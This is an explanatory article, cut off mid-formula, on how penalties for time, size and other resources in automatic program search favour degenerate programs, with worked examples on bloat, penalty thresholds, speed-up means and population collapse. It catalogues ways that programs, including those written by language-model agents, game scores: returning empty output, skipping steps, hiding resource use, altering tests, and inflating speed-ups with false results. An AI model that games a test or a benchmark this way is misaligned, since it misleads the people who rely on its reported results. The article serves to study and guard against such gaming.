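# Degenerate programs produced by penalties on time, size and other resources

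## How automatically written programs are scored and charged for resources

Computers can write programs by search. A search system generates many candidate programs, runs and scores each one, and produces more like those that scored well. Designers often lower a program's score as it uses more running time, code, memory or energy. This resource penalty is meant to produce fast, compact code, but it can also favour a degenerate solution, a program that scores well by avoiding or hiding resource use, or by defeating the test, without doing the intended task. Reports of such programs range from the 1990s, when researchers bred small programs by simulated evolution, to 2025 and 2026, when language models wrote code for graphics processors.

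### One generation of genetic programming

Genetic programming is an automatic search that keeps a population of programs, scores them, and makes new ones by varying and recombining the best. The programs are usually trees. In the tree for x + 1, the plus sign is the root, and x and 1 are the leaves. Each symbol is a node, and a program's size is its number of nodes.

The textbook *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) gives an example run, small enough to follow by hand, that searches for a program to compute x² + x + 1. Programs can use the variable x, random constants and the four arithmetic operations. The first four, generated at random, compute x + 1, x² + 1, the constant 2, and x. The system runs each program on 21 values of x between −1 and 1 and adds up the absolute differences between its outputs and the correct answers. The totals are 7.7, 11.0,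 17.98 and 28.7, respectively. Each total is the program's fitness, which the search uses to rank it. Lower fitness is better in this example, although higher is usually better elsewhere in the subject.

The system then selects parents at random, with odds that favour better programs but neither exclude poor ones nor guarantee that the best has offspring. In the worked example, the system copies x + 1 unchanged into the next generation. It then mutates the program for the constant 2, whose tree is 2 + 0, by replacing the 2 with a random fragment, x divided by x. The new program always returns 1, and its error falls from 17.98 to 11.0.

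Crossover produces the other two offspring by inserting a branch from one parent into a copy of another. One offspring is the program x again, which is no improvement. The other comes from replacing one x in x·x + 1 with the branch x + 1. This gives (x + 1)·x + 1, which equals x² + x + 1, so the error is zero and the run stops.

For real runs, Poli and colleagues recommend a population of at least 500 and say a run usually lasts ten to fifty generations, with no guarantee of an exact answer. The loop is the same, though, and only the score guides the search, because no step compares the code with the designer's purpose.

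Reinforcement learning changes the numerical weights of a language model that writes code, and it needs no stored population of programs. The model writes a program piece by piece, and its weights set the probability of each next piece. During training, the model writes programs for a task, and the training system runs them and computes a reward. An update to the weights then makes the choices behind high-reward programs more probable. The new candidates come from a model that has already learned from a large body of existing code, whereas genetic programming relies on random cuts and grafts. Both methods make some kinds of program more common based on a score computed by running the code, so an error in that computation can lead either method to favor the wrong programs.

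### Why designers charge for resources

Most of the computation goes into running the candidate programs. According to Poli and colleagues, the running time of an experiment is roughly the product of the number of runs, the number of generations, the population size, the average program size and the number of test cases. One run with 500 programs, 50 generations, 21 test cases and an average of 100 nodes per program requires about 52 million node evaluations. If the average program grows to 10,000 nodes, the run requires more than 5 billion.

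Bloat is the growth of evolved programs without a matching gain in task quality, and it appears even when nothing in the score rewards size. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, measured it on the 6-multiplexer, a small logic problem in which two of the six inputs select which of the other four to output. By generation 400, one typical program gave the right answer in all 64 possible cases, but only 111 of its 15,495 instructions could affect the output. In longer runs without a size limit, the largest trees had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes.

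Growth in a program's size does not by itself prove that the added code is wasted. *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (2019) describes runs on a numerical problem in which some programs reached 400 million nodes while fitness kept improving over thousands of generations. Small random programs may have to grow before they can handle every test case.

Researchers still disagree about what causes bloat. One explanation is that useless code protects programs from harmful changes. When crossover inserts new code there, the child performs as well as its parent, so larger parents produce good offspring more reliably. Langdon's measurements give this some support. Once his whole population had reached a perfect score, 99.6% of new programs over the next 500 generations differed from their parents only in code underneath a branch whose output never changed.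 A later theory, which Poli and colleagues helped to develop, is that crossover makes many programs too small to solve anything. Selection discards them, which raises the average size of the survivors. If that is right, crossover constantly supplies tiny programs, and only their poor scores keep them from spreading.

Bloat uses memory as well as time. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) adds that very large trees are hard or impossible for a person to interpret. They may also perform poorly on new inputs.

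Arithmetic trees without loops always finish, but a program in a language with jumps or loops can run forever, and no general procedure can determine in advance which programs will. Poli and colleagues describe an analysis of random programs in a simple machine language, where the probability of halting fell in proportion to 1/√L for programs of L instructions, so quadrupling the length halved the chance of halting. Without a cut-off, a single program that never halts could hold up the whole search.

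In other projects, efficiency is the main goal. The designers already have a working program and want one that does the same job in less time or with less energy.

### Four ways to charge

A **subtracted penalty** takes the form

score = f − λr,

where f is task quality, r is the amount of the resource used, and λ is the penalty weight. The weight sets how much task quality one unit of resource is worth. With program size as the resource, this is a common form of parsimony pressure, the general name for selection rules that favour smaller programs. A safe value of λ depends, among other things, on how much a program can score for no work.

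A **hard limit** is a fixed cut-off beyond which the system stops or fails a program. Programs below the limit receive no penalty, so one that takes 99% of the allowed time scores the same as one that takes 1%, if their answers are equally good.

A **tie-break on size** always puts task quality first. In *Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure* (Luke and Panait, 2002), selection preferred the smaller tree only when two programs had equal fitness or equal fitness rank. This rule doesn't require deciding how many nodes a correct answer is worth, but it has no effect without ties.

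A **speed-up ratio** is the running time of a reference program divided by the running time of the new one. If the reference takes 200 milliseconds and the new program takes 100, the ratio is 2.

The choice between these can reverse a ranking. Suppose program A passes 18 of 20 tests in 100 milliseconds, and program B passes 15 of them in 20 milliseconds. In this comparison, the tie-break below applies to time instead of size.

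| Charge | Score of A | Score of B | Higher rank |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 18 | 15 | A |
| Penalty of 0.01 per millisecond | 17 | 14.8 | A |
| Penalty of 0.05 per millisecond | 13 | 14 | B |
| Limit of 150 milliseconds | 18 | 15 | A |
| Limit of 50 milliseconds | fails | 15 | B |
| Tie-break on time | 18 | 15 | A |
| Speed-up over a 200-millisecond reference | 2 | 10 | B |

The two penalty rows differ only in λ. B scores higher than A once λ exceeds 0.0375, because the penalty for A's 80 extra milliseconds then outweighs the credit for its three extra tests. The 0.0375 threshold has no special significance in the task itself.

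The score in the speed-up row does not include test results, so a designer has to account for them with a separate rule. The ratio also grows rapidly as running time approaches zero. Cutting a program from 200 milliseconds to 100 raises its ratio from 1 to 2, while cutting it from 2 milliseconds to 1 raises the ratio from 100 to 200. With a subtracted penalty, the most a program can save is the whole penalty, but the ratio has no upper limit, so a program that returns almost instantly can earn an enormous one.

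Designers must also decide what to count. Code length is easy to measure, but a short loop can run for hours, and length depends on how the system represents programs. Because of this dependence, Sambo's doctoral thesis (2022) proposed measuring an evolved program's complexity by its evaluation time instead of its size. Time, however, has measurement problems of its own.

### CPU time and wall-clock time

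CPU time is the time the processor spends running a program. Wall-clock time is the time that elapses while the program runs. The two often differ. On a busy machine, the time a program spends waiting for the processor adds to its wall-clock time but not to its CPU time. A program that keeps four processor cores busy for one second uses four seconds of CPU time.

When a process sleeps for, say, ten seconds, the operating system takes it off the processor and runs something else. The process executes no instructions until the ten seconds are up, so the wait uses almost no CPU time.

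An idle loop uses much more CPU time to wait. It repeatedly checks whether a condition has changed, perhaps millions of times a second. The program makes no progress on its task, but the processor is working throughout, so CPU time rises about as fast as wall-clock time.

A limit on CPU time will stop an idle loop but may never stop a sleeping process. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes evolved programs that slept forever under such a limit. A limit on wall-clock time stops both, but other work on the machine can slow a program down, so the same code may pass on one run and fail on the next.

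### Degenerate solutions and incomplete tests

Degenerate solutions fall into four kinds, and one program may combine several of them:

- **Doing nothing:** the program returns at once with an empty or constant output.
- **Doing less:** the program performs part of the task and leaves out work that the score does not sufficiently reward.
- **Hiding the cost:** the program uses time or another resource where the measurement does not register it.
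- **Altering the test:** the program changes the files, timer or expected answers that determine its score.

Whether such a program passes depends heavily on the tests. Langdon could test his logic programs on every possible input, because six true-or-false inputs have only 64 combinations. Most tasks have far more. A function of two 32-bit integers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. Test suites for such tasks cover only a sample of the inputs, so a program can pass every test and still give wrong answers on other inputs.

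Testing covers only some of a program's possible inputs and only some of its effects. If a test only compares the output with the expected answer, a program that gives that answer but also deletes a file will pass.

In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) look back on GenProg, their system for repairing faulty C programs by genetic programming. GenProg relied on tests alone to judge whether a repair was correct, and tests are also used to evaluate repairs from newer machine-learning systems. They write that any test suite is a partial specification, and that it is always possible to construct a program that passes the suite but fails the full, unwritten specification. They also cite studies in which roughly 30% of random changes to source code did not harm the program's observed behaviour. Some of those changes are improvements or make no difference,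 but others may have broken something that no test exercised.

It can be hard to tell a degenerate program from a sound one. One GenProg repair to OpenLDAP, a directory server, removed a faulty loop that checked very large request tags, which left the server able to accept tags only up to 127. OpenLDAP defines just 30 tags, so Le Goues and colleagues count the behaviour as identical in practice. That judgement required knowledge of how people use the server, which the tests alone could not provide.

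A resource penalty makes gaps in the tests more dangerous. Suppose two programs pass every test, but one of them skips a step that no test covers. They would tie on test results alone, but a penalty on running time gives the program that skips the step a better score.

The penalty can also do harm when the tests are complete. If λ is large enough, a program that visibly fails the task may still outrank one that performs it, because its lower penalty more than offsets the lost test points. The designer then needs to change the penalty, since better tests would not help. To find out whether the tests or the penalty is at fault, a designer can score the programs again without the penalty. The tests are too weak if the degenerate program still does as well as a working one, and the penalty was too large if it now scores lower. This comparison needs a program already known to work, which designers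 identify with held-out tests not used in the search or by having a person read the code.

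## When doing nothing earns the best score

A program that does no work gives up quality and saves cost. Under a subtracted penalty, let the correct program have quality f₁ and cost r₁, and the do-nothing program quality f₀ and cost r₀. The do-nothing program has the higher score when

f₀ − λr₀ > f₁ − λr₁.

If the correct program costs more, this rearranges to

λ > (f₁ − f₀) / (r₁ − r₀).

The do-nothing program outscores the correct one when the penalty weight exceeds the difference in their quality divided by the difference in their resource use.

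### A sorting task with ten tests

Suppose a search is looking for a program that sorts lists of numbers. Each of ten tests supplies a list and compares the program's output with the correctly sorted list. The penalty is on size, measured in nodes, and three of the candidates are:

- a 1-node program that always returns an empty list, and passes one test because one of the ten lists is empty
- a 12-node program that only puts the first two numbers in order, and passes three tests
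- a 40-node program that sorts correctly and passes all ten

The correct program passes nine more tests than the empty-list program and uses 39 more nodes, so the threshold is 9/39, or about 0.231. The same calculation gives 2/11, or about 0.182, for the partial and empty-list programs, and 7/28, or 0.25, for the correct and partial programs.

| Penalty weight λ | Empty list (1 node) | Partial (12 nodes) | Correct (40 nodes) | Winner |
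|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 6.00 | Correct |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.00 | Correct |
| 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.40 | Empty list |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.60 | −2.00 | Empty list |

A designer can't calculate these thresholds in advance, because they depend on the size of a correct program that the search has yet to find. If the smallest correct program needed 100 nodes, the threshold would fall from 0.231 to 9/99, or 0.091. The thresholds also depend on the score a program can get for doing nothing. If the task is to detect a rare fault, always answering "no fault" might pass nine tests out of ten. A correct program would then pass only one more test, and if it had 40 nodes, the threshold would drop to 1/39, or 0.026.

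If the designer limits program size, λ can be set low enough that no saving in size offsets a lost test. When programs have between 1 and 40 nodes and each test is worth one point, any λ below 1/39 is low enough, because the largest possible saving is 39 nodes. The penalty then affects the ranking only among programs that pass the same number of tests.

In constrained optimisation, a penalty discourages solutions that break a rule. Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, use the term critical penalty coefficient for the penalty weight at which two candidates swap ranks. If the weight is below the smallest critical value in a population, the penalty has no effect on the ranking, which they call underpenalization. If the weight is above the largest, quality has no effect, which they call overpenalization. For the three sorting programs, these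 limits are 0.182 and 0.25. Runarsson and Yao point out that the limits depend on the current population and may change between generations, so a weight that suits one stage of a search may not suit another.

The usual advice in that field is the minimum penalty rule. Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, describes it as keeping the penalty just high enough that no forbidden solution scores best. He adds that the rule is hard to apply because designers often don't know where the boundary between permitted and forbidden solutions lies.

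An excessive penalty does more harm when it applies to resources than when it applies to constraints. A solution that obeys all the constraints incurs no penalty, but every program uses some time and memory, and a correct program usually uses more than an empty one. Runarsson and Yao expect an excessive constraint penalty to produce a permitted solution, though possibly a very poor one. An excessive resource penalty produces the program that uses the fewest resources, which for most tasks is useless.

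### The stepping-stone problem

At λ = 0.2 the correct sorting program has the best score of the three, but the penalty can still keep a search from finding it. A search that starts with tiny programs is very unlikely to assemble 40 correct nodes in one change, so it has to pass through programs that do part of the job. With this penalty, the partial program scores only 0.6, while the empty-list program scores 0.8 for doing nothing.

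The correct program therefore has to win the final comparison, and the programs leading to it have to survive long enough to be improved. If a search accepts only improvements, every step must raise quality by more than λ times the number of nodes it adds. The step with the smallest gain per node sets the upper limit on λ, which in this example is 0.182 instead of 0.231. Genetic programming is less strict because a poor program still has some chance of becoming a parent, so a partial program may last for a few generations, though it probably won't. A later section describes populations that failed in this way.

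Even a tie-break on size can remove an intermediate program that the search needs to reach a better one. Kötzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues (2018) proved this for a deliberately simple problem in *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover*. Each program is a collection of symbols. Each variable has a positive and a negative symbol, and it earns a point once the positive copies outnumber the negative ones by at least c. The search adds, deletes or replaces one symbol at a time. It keeps a change that raises the score, and if the score stays the same, it prefers the smaller program.

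Suppose c = 2 and a program contains no copies of some variable. Adding one positive copy earns nothing and makes the program larger, so the search rejects it. Two copies would earn the point, but the search never keeps the first, so its expected running time is infinite. Letting the search add c symbols at once helps only a little, because with n variables the chance of adding the right ones is on the order of 1/nᶜ. Without the tie-break favoring smaller programs, useless copies can build up by chance until the variable scores. The evidence that this works efficiently comes from experiments rather than a proof.

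Breaking ties in favor of smaller programs can also help a search succeed. In another problem that Kötzing and colleagues analysed, extra copies of a variable that already scores earn a small bonus. The search solves this problem efficiently with the tie-break, but without it, programs fill up with these copies and some variables almost certainly never score. Both problems are artificial, but the results show that the effect of penalizing size depends on whether the useful steps add code before they improve quality.

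A similar result holds for sorting. Lissovoi and Oliveto (2019), in *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming*, review proofs about programs whose leaves are numbers. Reading the leaves from left to right and ignoring repeats gives a sequence, which the search tries to sort. Researchers compared five measures of how well sorted the sequence is. With three of them, a search that changes one leaf at a time and breaks ties by size can get stuck forever.

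A list of four numbers shows how. One of the three measures counts the sorted blocks in the sequence and adds the number of missing elements, and a lower score is better. The sequence 3, 4, 1, 2 has two sorted blocks and nothing missing, so it scores 2. Deleting a number, or replacing it with a copy of another, leaves an element missing and makes the score worse. Inserting a second 1 at the front gives 1, 3, 4, 2 once the repeat is ignored. That still has two blocks, so the score is unchanged, and the tie-break rejects the insertion because it makes the program larger. No other single insertion sorts the list either. Without the tie-break, the search could keep the extra 1 and then insert a 2 after it, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4.

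Lissovoi and Oliveto report that a search with two separate objectives, quality and size, avoids this problem. It keeps a program unless another is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. Short but incomplete sequences such as 1, 2 and 1, 2, 3 therefore survive, and adding a 4 to the second completes it. For all five measures, this search finds the complete set of best trade-offs in expected time that grows polynomially with the length of the list.

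The proofs of failure rely on unfavourable starting programs and on a search limited to one change at a time. In experiments, a version that could make several changes at once seemed efficient, with or without the tie-break, on all five measures except the count of sorted blocks.

### Trade-offs that no weight can select

Some useful programs can't win at any value of λ. Consider three programs with the following costs and qualities.

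| Program | Cost | Quality |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cheap | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 5 | 4 |
| Full | 10 | 10 |

Each of the three programs is a reasonable choice for some budget, since none both performs better and uses fewer resources than another. The middle program outscores the minimal one only if 4 − 5λ > −λ, which requires λ < 1. It outscores the full program only if 4 − 5λ > 10 − 10λ, which requires λ > 1.2. No λ satisfies both conditions, so a designer who adjusts λ to find a compromise will never see the middle program score highest. As λ rises past about 1.11, the highest-scoring program changes directly from the full one to the minimal one.

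No value of λ selects the middle program because, on a graph of quality against resource use, it lies below the straight line from the program that uses the least to the full program. At a resource use of 5, the line's height is about 4.44, and the middle program's quality is 4. If its quality were 5, it would lie above the line, and any λ between 1 and 1.25 would select it.

This is a general property of scores that add up several goals with fixed weights. A program is non-dominated if no alternative is at least as good on every goal and better on one, and the non-dominated programs form the Pareto front. *ParetoChat* (2026) distinguishes supported points on the front, which a weighted sum can select with some set of weights, from unsupported points, which no set of weights can select. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains that when the whole front bows toward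 worse values between its two ends, a weighted sum can reach only those ends. The textbook warns against weighted sums when the designer doesn't know the shape of the front beforehand, and in program search the designer rarely does.

*An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) credits the result to work by Koski in 1985 and to Das and Dennis's *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (1997).

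If all the weights in a weighted sum are positive, the option with the best total is always non-dominated, according to a theorem in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026). A program therefore never gets the best score when another has the same measured quality and uses fewer resources. The converse holds only when the Pareto front has a suitable shape. Otherwise, a program can be the best available for its budget and still not have the best total at any weight.

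Economists and operations researchers met the same limit when they put prices on scarce resources. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* calls the use of such prices "fail-safe" because any solution they produce is a true one, but the method is not guaranteed to solve every problem. For problems with yes-or-no choices, *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* shows that the method can produce an optimal solution only if that solution is a corner point of a certain convex set. In the example above, no price per unit of cost selects the middle program. A hard limit of 6 selects it because the limit excludes the full program, and the middle program has the highest quality of those that remain.

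The same geometry explains the stepping-stone problem. On a graph of tests passed against size for the three sorting programs, the line from the empty-list program to the correct one passes through about 3.54 tests at 12 nodes, but the 12-node partial program passes only 3. The complete program can have the best score while the partial one scores worse than the empty-list program exactly when the partial program lies below such a line. Here that happens for λ between 0.182 and 0.231. The risk is therefore greatest in tasks where a program earns most of its marks only when the last pieces of code are in place.

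### When an empty output passes every test

So far the sorting tests have compared each output with the correct answer. Suppose the designer instead checks only that the output is in order. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the 1-node program now passes all ten tests. It ties with the correct program on quality, and the threshold becomes 0/39, or zero.

Any positive penalty weight λ now puts the empty-list program first, because it scores 10 − λ and the correct program scores 10 − 40λ. Setting λ to zero and breaking ties on size produces the same winner. A hard limit that both programs meet leaves them tied, even though only one of them sorts. The program-repair system GenProg produced a real program of this kind, which a later section describes.

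Adding more lists would not help, since an empty output is sorted whatever the input. The test also has to check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The program that always returns an empty list then passes only the test whose input is empty, and the threshold returns to 0.231.

At λ = 0.3 the empty-list program still scores best, but the penalty now has to outweigh nine failed tests. With the weak test, the programs were tied, so any penalty was enough to put the empty-list program ahead.

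### Speed-up ratios and their averages

Speed-up ratios also have a threshold beyond which a program that does nothing outscores a correct one. Suppose a designer multiplies the number of tests passed by the speed-up over a 200-millisecond reference. A correct program that takes 100 milliseconds has a speed-up of 2 and passes ten tests, so it scores 20. A program that returns an empty list in 0.01 milliseconds passes only one test, but its speed-up is 20,000, so it scores 20,000.

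With this kind of score, the do-nothing program wins if the ratio of running times is greater than the ratio of test results. The correct program passes ten times as many tests, so it wins only if the do-nothing program is less than ten times as fast. A do-nothing program that passes no tests scores zero at any speed, but if it passes even one easy test, it can win by being fast enough.

Averaging speed-ups over several tasks creates another weakness, because one false result can inflate the average. Suppose a system produces nine valid speed-ups of 1.2 times and one false speed-up of 100 times. The arithmetic mean, which adds the ten numbers and divides by ten, is about 11.1. The geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the tenth root, is 1.87. The harmonic mean, which divides ten by the sum of the reciprocals, is 1.33.

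| Ten speed-ups | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nine at 1.2, false result counted as 1 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Nine at 1.2, false result of 100 | 11.08 | 1.87 | 1.33 |
| Nine at 1.2, false result of 1,000,000 | 100,001.08 | 4.69 | 1.33 |

The geometric mean reduces the effect of the false result but still has no upper limit. If the other nine results stay as they are, the harmonic mean can't exceed 1.33 in this example, however fast the false program appears to be. If five of the ten results were false, that limit would rise to 2.4.

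Benchmark designers disagree about which mean to use to average speed-ups. *KernelGenBench* (2026), a benchmark of code for graphics processors, uses the geometric mean. It gives the example of one test that runs twice as fast and another that takes twice as long. Their speed-ups are 2 and 0.5, so the arithmetic mean is 1.25, which suggests an improvement, while the geometric mean is 1. If the old program is measured against the new one instead, the two ratios swap and the arithmetic mean is still 1.25, so each program appears 25% faster than the other. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) warns that the choice of baseline can distort arithmetic and harmonic means and even change rankings, a problem the geometric mean avoids when all results share the same baseline.

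Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GSO*, chose the harmonic mean for a different reason. In their benchmark, language-model agents try to speed up existing software across 102 tasks. Shetty and colleagues point out that speed-ups of 0.1 and 1,000 on two tests have a geometric mean of 10, although one test now takes ten times as long. The harmonic mean is 0.2. They report that agents do produce lopsided results like these.

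The harmonic mean resists extreme values because it amounts to averaging the fraction of time saved, which cannexceed 100%. A speed-up of 1.2 saves about 17% of the original time, and a speed-up of 100 saves 99%. The limit applies to genuine speed-ups too, so raising one from 100 to 1,000 saves only another 0.9% of the original time and barely changes the harmonic mean.

The choice of mean can decide which system ranks first. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which measures how much agents speed up whole applications, reports that Hy4-Preview had the highest geometric mean speed-up, at 2.13 times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on the benchmark's main score, which ranks systems in the same order as the harmonic mean. The main score counts an incorrect or slower submission as a speed-up of 1, as though the agent had left the program unchanged. Under that rule, the false 100 in the example counts as 1 and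 all three means are about 1.18, but only if the correctness check identifies the result as false.

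## How size penalties make populations collapse

A population collapses when tiny programs take it over and the search does not recover. This can happen even at a penalty weight that would rank a correct program first, because tiny programs usually take over before the search has found a correct one.

### From poor programs to tiny ones

At the start of a search, the programs are random and nearly all are poor. Large programs do hardly better than small ones, so size can determine which programs become parents. The table shows two invented populations for the sorting task, with a penalty of 0.1 per node. In the earlier sorting example, the correct 40-node program scored well ahead with the same penalty.

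| Size in nodes | Tests passed, early population | Score | Tests passed, later population | Score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 4.1 |
| 13 | 2 | 0.7 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 17 | 2 | 0.3 | 9 | 7.3 |

The single node has the best score in the early population and the worst in the later one. The penalty is the same in both, but extra nodes bring more extra quality in the later population. A straight line fitted to tests passed against size rises by 0.075 tests per node in the early population and by 0.5 in the later one. If b is this slope and s is size, then

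Cov(f − λs, s) = (b − λ) Var(s).

The left side is the covariance of score and size, which is positive when larger programs tend to score higher. The variance of size can't be negative, so the sign depends on whether b is greater than λ. At λ = 0.1, selection favours smaller programs early on and larger ones later, but a population that shrinks too far at the start never reaches the later stage.

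Crossover produces the small programs. When two parents exchange branches, their children have the same total number of nodes as the parents, but one child can be much smaller than the other. *The Influence of Mutation on Population Dynamics in Multiobjective Genetic Programming* (Badran and Rockett, 2010) describes the extreme case, in which crossover picks the root of one parent and a leaf of the other, so one child is a single node and the other has all the remaining nodes.

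Crossover is more likely to produce a single-node child as programs shrink. Suppose both parents are full binary trees of the same size, and crossover picks every node with equal probability. With 127 nodes in each parent, a given child has about a 0.4% chance of being a single node. With 7 nodes the chance is 8%, and with 3 nodes it is 22%. Selection then favors the small child over the large one, so the next generation starts from a lower average size.

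Two single-node parents can only swap their nodes, so their children are the same two programs. Once every program in the population is a single node, crossover can't produce anything larger. The population has also lost its functions, because functions are a tree's inner nodes and a single node is only a variable or a constant. Removing the penalty at this point would not help unless mutation brought the functions back.

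Populations can lose their variety without a size penalty. Lissovoi and Oliveto repeat a warning from Poli and colleagues that, when the set of tests is fixed, the offspring of an early program that did well on some of the tests may take over, even though that program can't fit the rest. Those offspring may still contain functions and branches that crossover can rearrange, which a population that has collapsed to single nodes lacks.

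### Failed populations and misleading averages

Researchers had good reason to penalise size despite this risk. Soule, Foster and Dickinson (1996), in *Code Growth in Genetic Programming*, found that unconstrained programs grew indefinitely, whether or not the growth improved their solutions. Most of the new code had no function. When the researchers removed such code, the programs filled up with code that could have had an effect but never ran. Only a penalty on length limited the programs' size. In his doctoral dissertation, Soule went on to study code growth on three test problems from very different fields and examined parsimony pressure as a possible solution.

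However, the penalty often made average performance worse. In 1998 Soule and Foster traced the poor averages to populations they called "failed". Other populations did well under the penalty, but the failed ones pulled the average down.

Suppose ten runs without a penalty all score 80. With a penalty, eight runs score 90 and two collapse and score 20. The average falls to 76, so the penalty looks slightly harmful, although it improved eight runs and ruined two. A designer who sees only the average might abandon the penalty, but the individual scores show that it could be worth keeping if collapsing runs can be detected early enough and restarted.

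Soule and Foster measured the relationship between program size and performance within each population, and found that it partly indicated whether the population would succeed or fail. The covariance formula suggests a plausible reason. If larger programs perform clearly better, b is high and can offset the penalty. But even a small penalty pushes the population towards smaller programs when size and performance are nearly unrelated.

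A weak relationship between size and performance isn't always a bad sign, which may be why it is only a partial indicator. In Langdon's long runs on the multiplexer problem, whole populations reached a perfect score and then differed almost entirely in code that had no effect. Size and performance would be nearly unrelated in such a population, but it could safely lose a lot of code. The measure is more informative alongside performance itself, since a weak relationship is dangerous when the programs perform poorly.

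### Size as a second objective

Designers can avoid choosing λ by treating error and size as separate objectives and favouring non-dominated programs. In the sorting problem that Lissovoi and Oliveto reviewed, this method succeeded because it kept short, incomplete programs until the search completed them. Keeping short programs can also fill a population with minimal ones. No program is smaller than a single node, so the single node with the lowest error is always non-dominated, however high that error is. Its copies are non-dominated too, and they can make up most of a fixed-size population.

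Much of the research on this problem used parity, a task that gives small programs an unusual advantage. The program has to report whether the number of true inputs is even. With six inputs there are 64 cases, and a program that ignores even one input gets exactly 32 of them right. The cases form pairs that differ only in the ignored input. The two cases in a pair have opposite correct answers, but the program gives the same output for both, so it gets one of them right.

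Every program that reads fewer than six inputs therefore has the same error as a single node, and is dominated if it is larger. A tree built from two-argument functions needs at least 11 nodes to read all six inputs, so no tree with 2 to 10 nodes can improve on a single node.

De Jong, Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Reducing Bloat and Promoting Diversity using Multi-Objective Methods*, added diversity as an objective alongside performance and small size. Their search solved parity problems with three, four and five inputs more efficiently than basic genetic programming had in published results, and it found what they believed to be the smallest possible solutions. They selected only non-dominated programs, which kept the populations extremely small, but the programs remained varied enough for the search to continue.

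In *Multi-Objective Methods for Tree Size Control* (2003), De Jong and Pollack found that with crossover alone and no protection for diversity, their populations rapidly turned into single nodes. They explained that a search can reduce size by selecting the smaller programs it already has, but it has to discover better programs to reduce error. They concluded that size control with separate objectives needs an explicit mechanism to maintain diversity. With one, their method greatly reduced bloat on all three test problems and achieved better fitness for the same amount of computation.

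Badran and Rockett doubted that diversity mechanisms were necessary. They had used error and size as objectives for years without one and had not seen a collapse, yet anonymous reviewers kept citing de Jong and Pollack against them, and one said that such methods "do not work". Badran and Rockett noticed that de Jong and Pollack's collapsing runs had used no mutation. The successful runs had added both mutation and diversity protection, so either could have made the difference.

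To separate the two, Badran and Rockett ran the six-input parity task with mutation but no diversity protection. Each population had 100 trees. Half started as full trees of 127 nodes, and the rest started with between one and seven levels, so about seven were probably single nodes from the beginning. In each generation, the search copied the 34 best-ranked trees unchanged and bred 66 new ones.

When Badran and Rockett used crossover alone, the population collapsed in every one of many tens of runs. With one of the two crossover methods, it collapsed in only about ten generations. They then mutated every child by replacing a branch with a random one, and none of many tens of runs collapsed.

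They obtained the same results on four classification tasks with real data, including medical records. Small programs can score well on these tasks, unlike on parity. On the liver-disorder data, programs of about ten nodes could classify three-quarters of the training cases correctly. A population can therefore collapse even when useful intermediate programs exist.

In further experiments, allowing mutation only at the root, where it replaces the whole tree, prevented collapse, but allowing it everywhere except the root did not. A single-node tree has only a root, so it can't mutate under the second rule. When Badran and Rockett mutated only 25%, 50% or 75% of the children, the populations partly collapsed, though less at the higher rates.

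Banning the smallest programs did not prevent the collapse. When trees had a minimum depth and there was no mutation, every tree in the population ended up at exactly that depth. The larger trees that survive may solve some tasks, but the designer has then fixed their size in advance, and much of the variety is still lost.

Badran and Rockett also tested SPEA2, a standard algorithm for optimizing several objectives at once, which keeps an archive of good programs and removes those whose results are too similar. Without mutation, about half of the archive consisted of single nodes, and its 100 places held only around five different trees. Most of the variety had gone by the time the archive was full, which is when SPEA2 starts removing similar programs.

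Mutation was enough to prevent collapse in the settings tested, so de Jong and Pollack's diversity mechanism was not essential there. The experiments don't show that this mechanism would have failed without mutation, because SPEA2 removes similar programs late, whereas de Jong and colleagues made diversity an objective throughout the search. Badran and Rockett regarded whether it would have failed as a side issue because they preferred mutation, which introduces new code and takes less computation.

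Mutation may prevent collapse partly by replacing some programs entirely. One of the two mutation methods picked the root about half the time and then replaced the whole child with a new random tree of 127 nodes, so about half of the children inherited nothing from their parents. Even when mutation prevented total collapse, most programs could still end up very small. In one set of runs on the liver data, the average program had only 3.2 nodes at the end, although the programs with the lowest training error averaged 9.4.

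### Joining whole parents

Mutation replaces lost code with random code. Kötzing and colleagues analysed a form of crossover that keeps all the code of both parents. They applied it to their problem in which a variable scores only when it has c more positive copies than negative ones. In this problem, the tie-break on size prevents a search that makes single changes from collecting those copies one at a time.

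The new method starts with a population of random programs and improves each one separately by single changes, still using the tie-break. This local search runs long enough that it will, with high probability, try deleting every symbol, so it removes those that don't contribute to the score. When c = 2, the stripped program consists of two positive copies of each variable that scores.

The method then pairs each program with a random partner and joins the two whole trees under a new root. If one parent scores on variables 1, 2 and 5 and the other scores on 2 and 3, the joined program scores on 1, 2, 3 and 5. Another round of local search removes the surplus copies of variable 2. The result replaces the first parent if it is at least as good.

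Joining works because the search no longer has to build each pair of copies from nothing. Some pairs are already present by chance. Kötzing and colleagues show that if a random program has ν symbols per variable, the fraction of variables with k positive and ℓ negative copies is close to

e^(−ν) (ν/2)^(k+ℓ) / (k! ℓ!).

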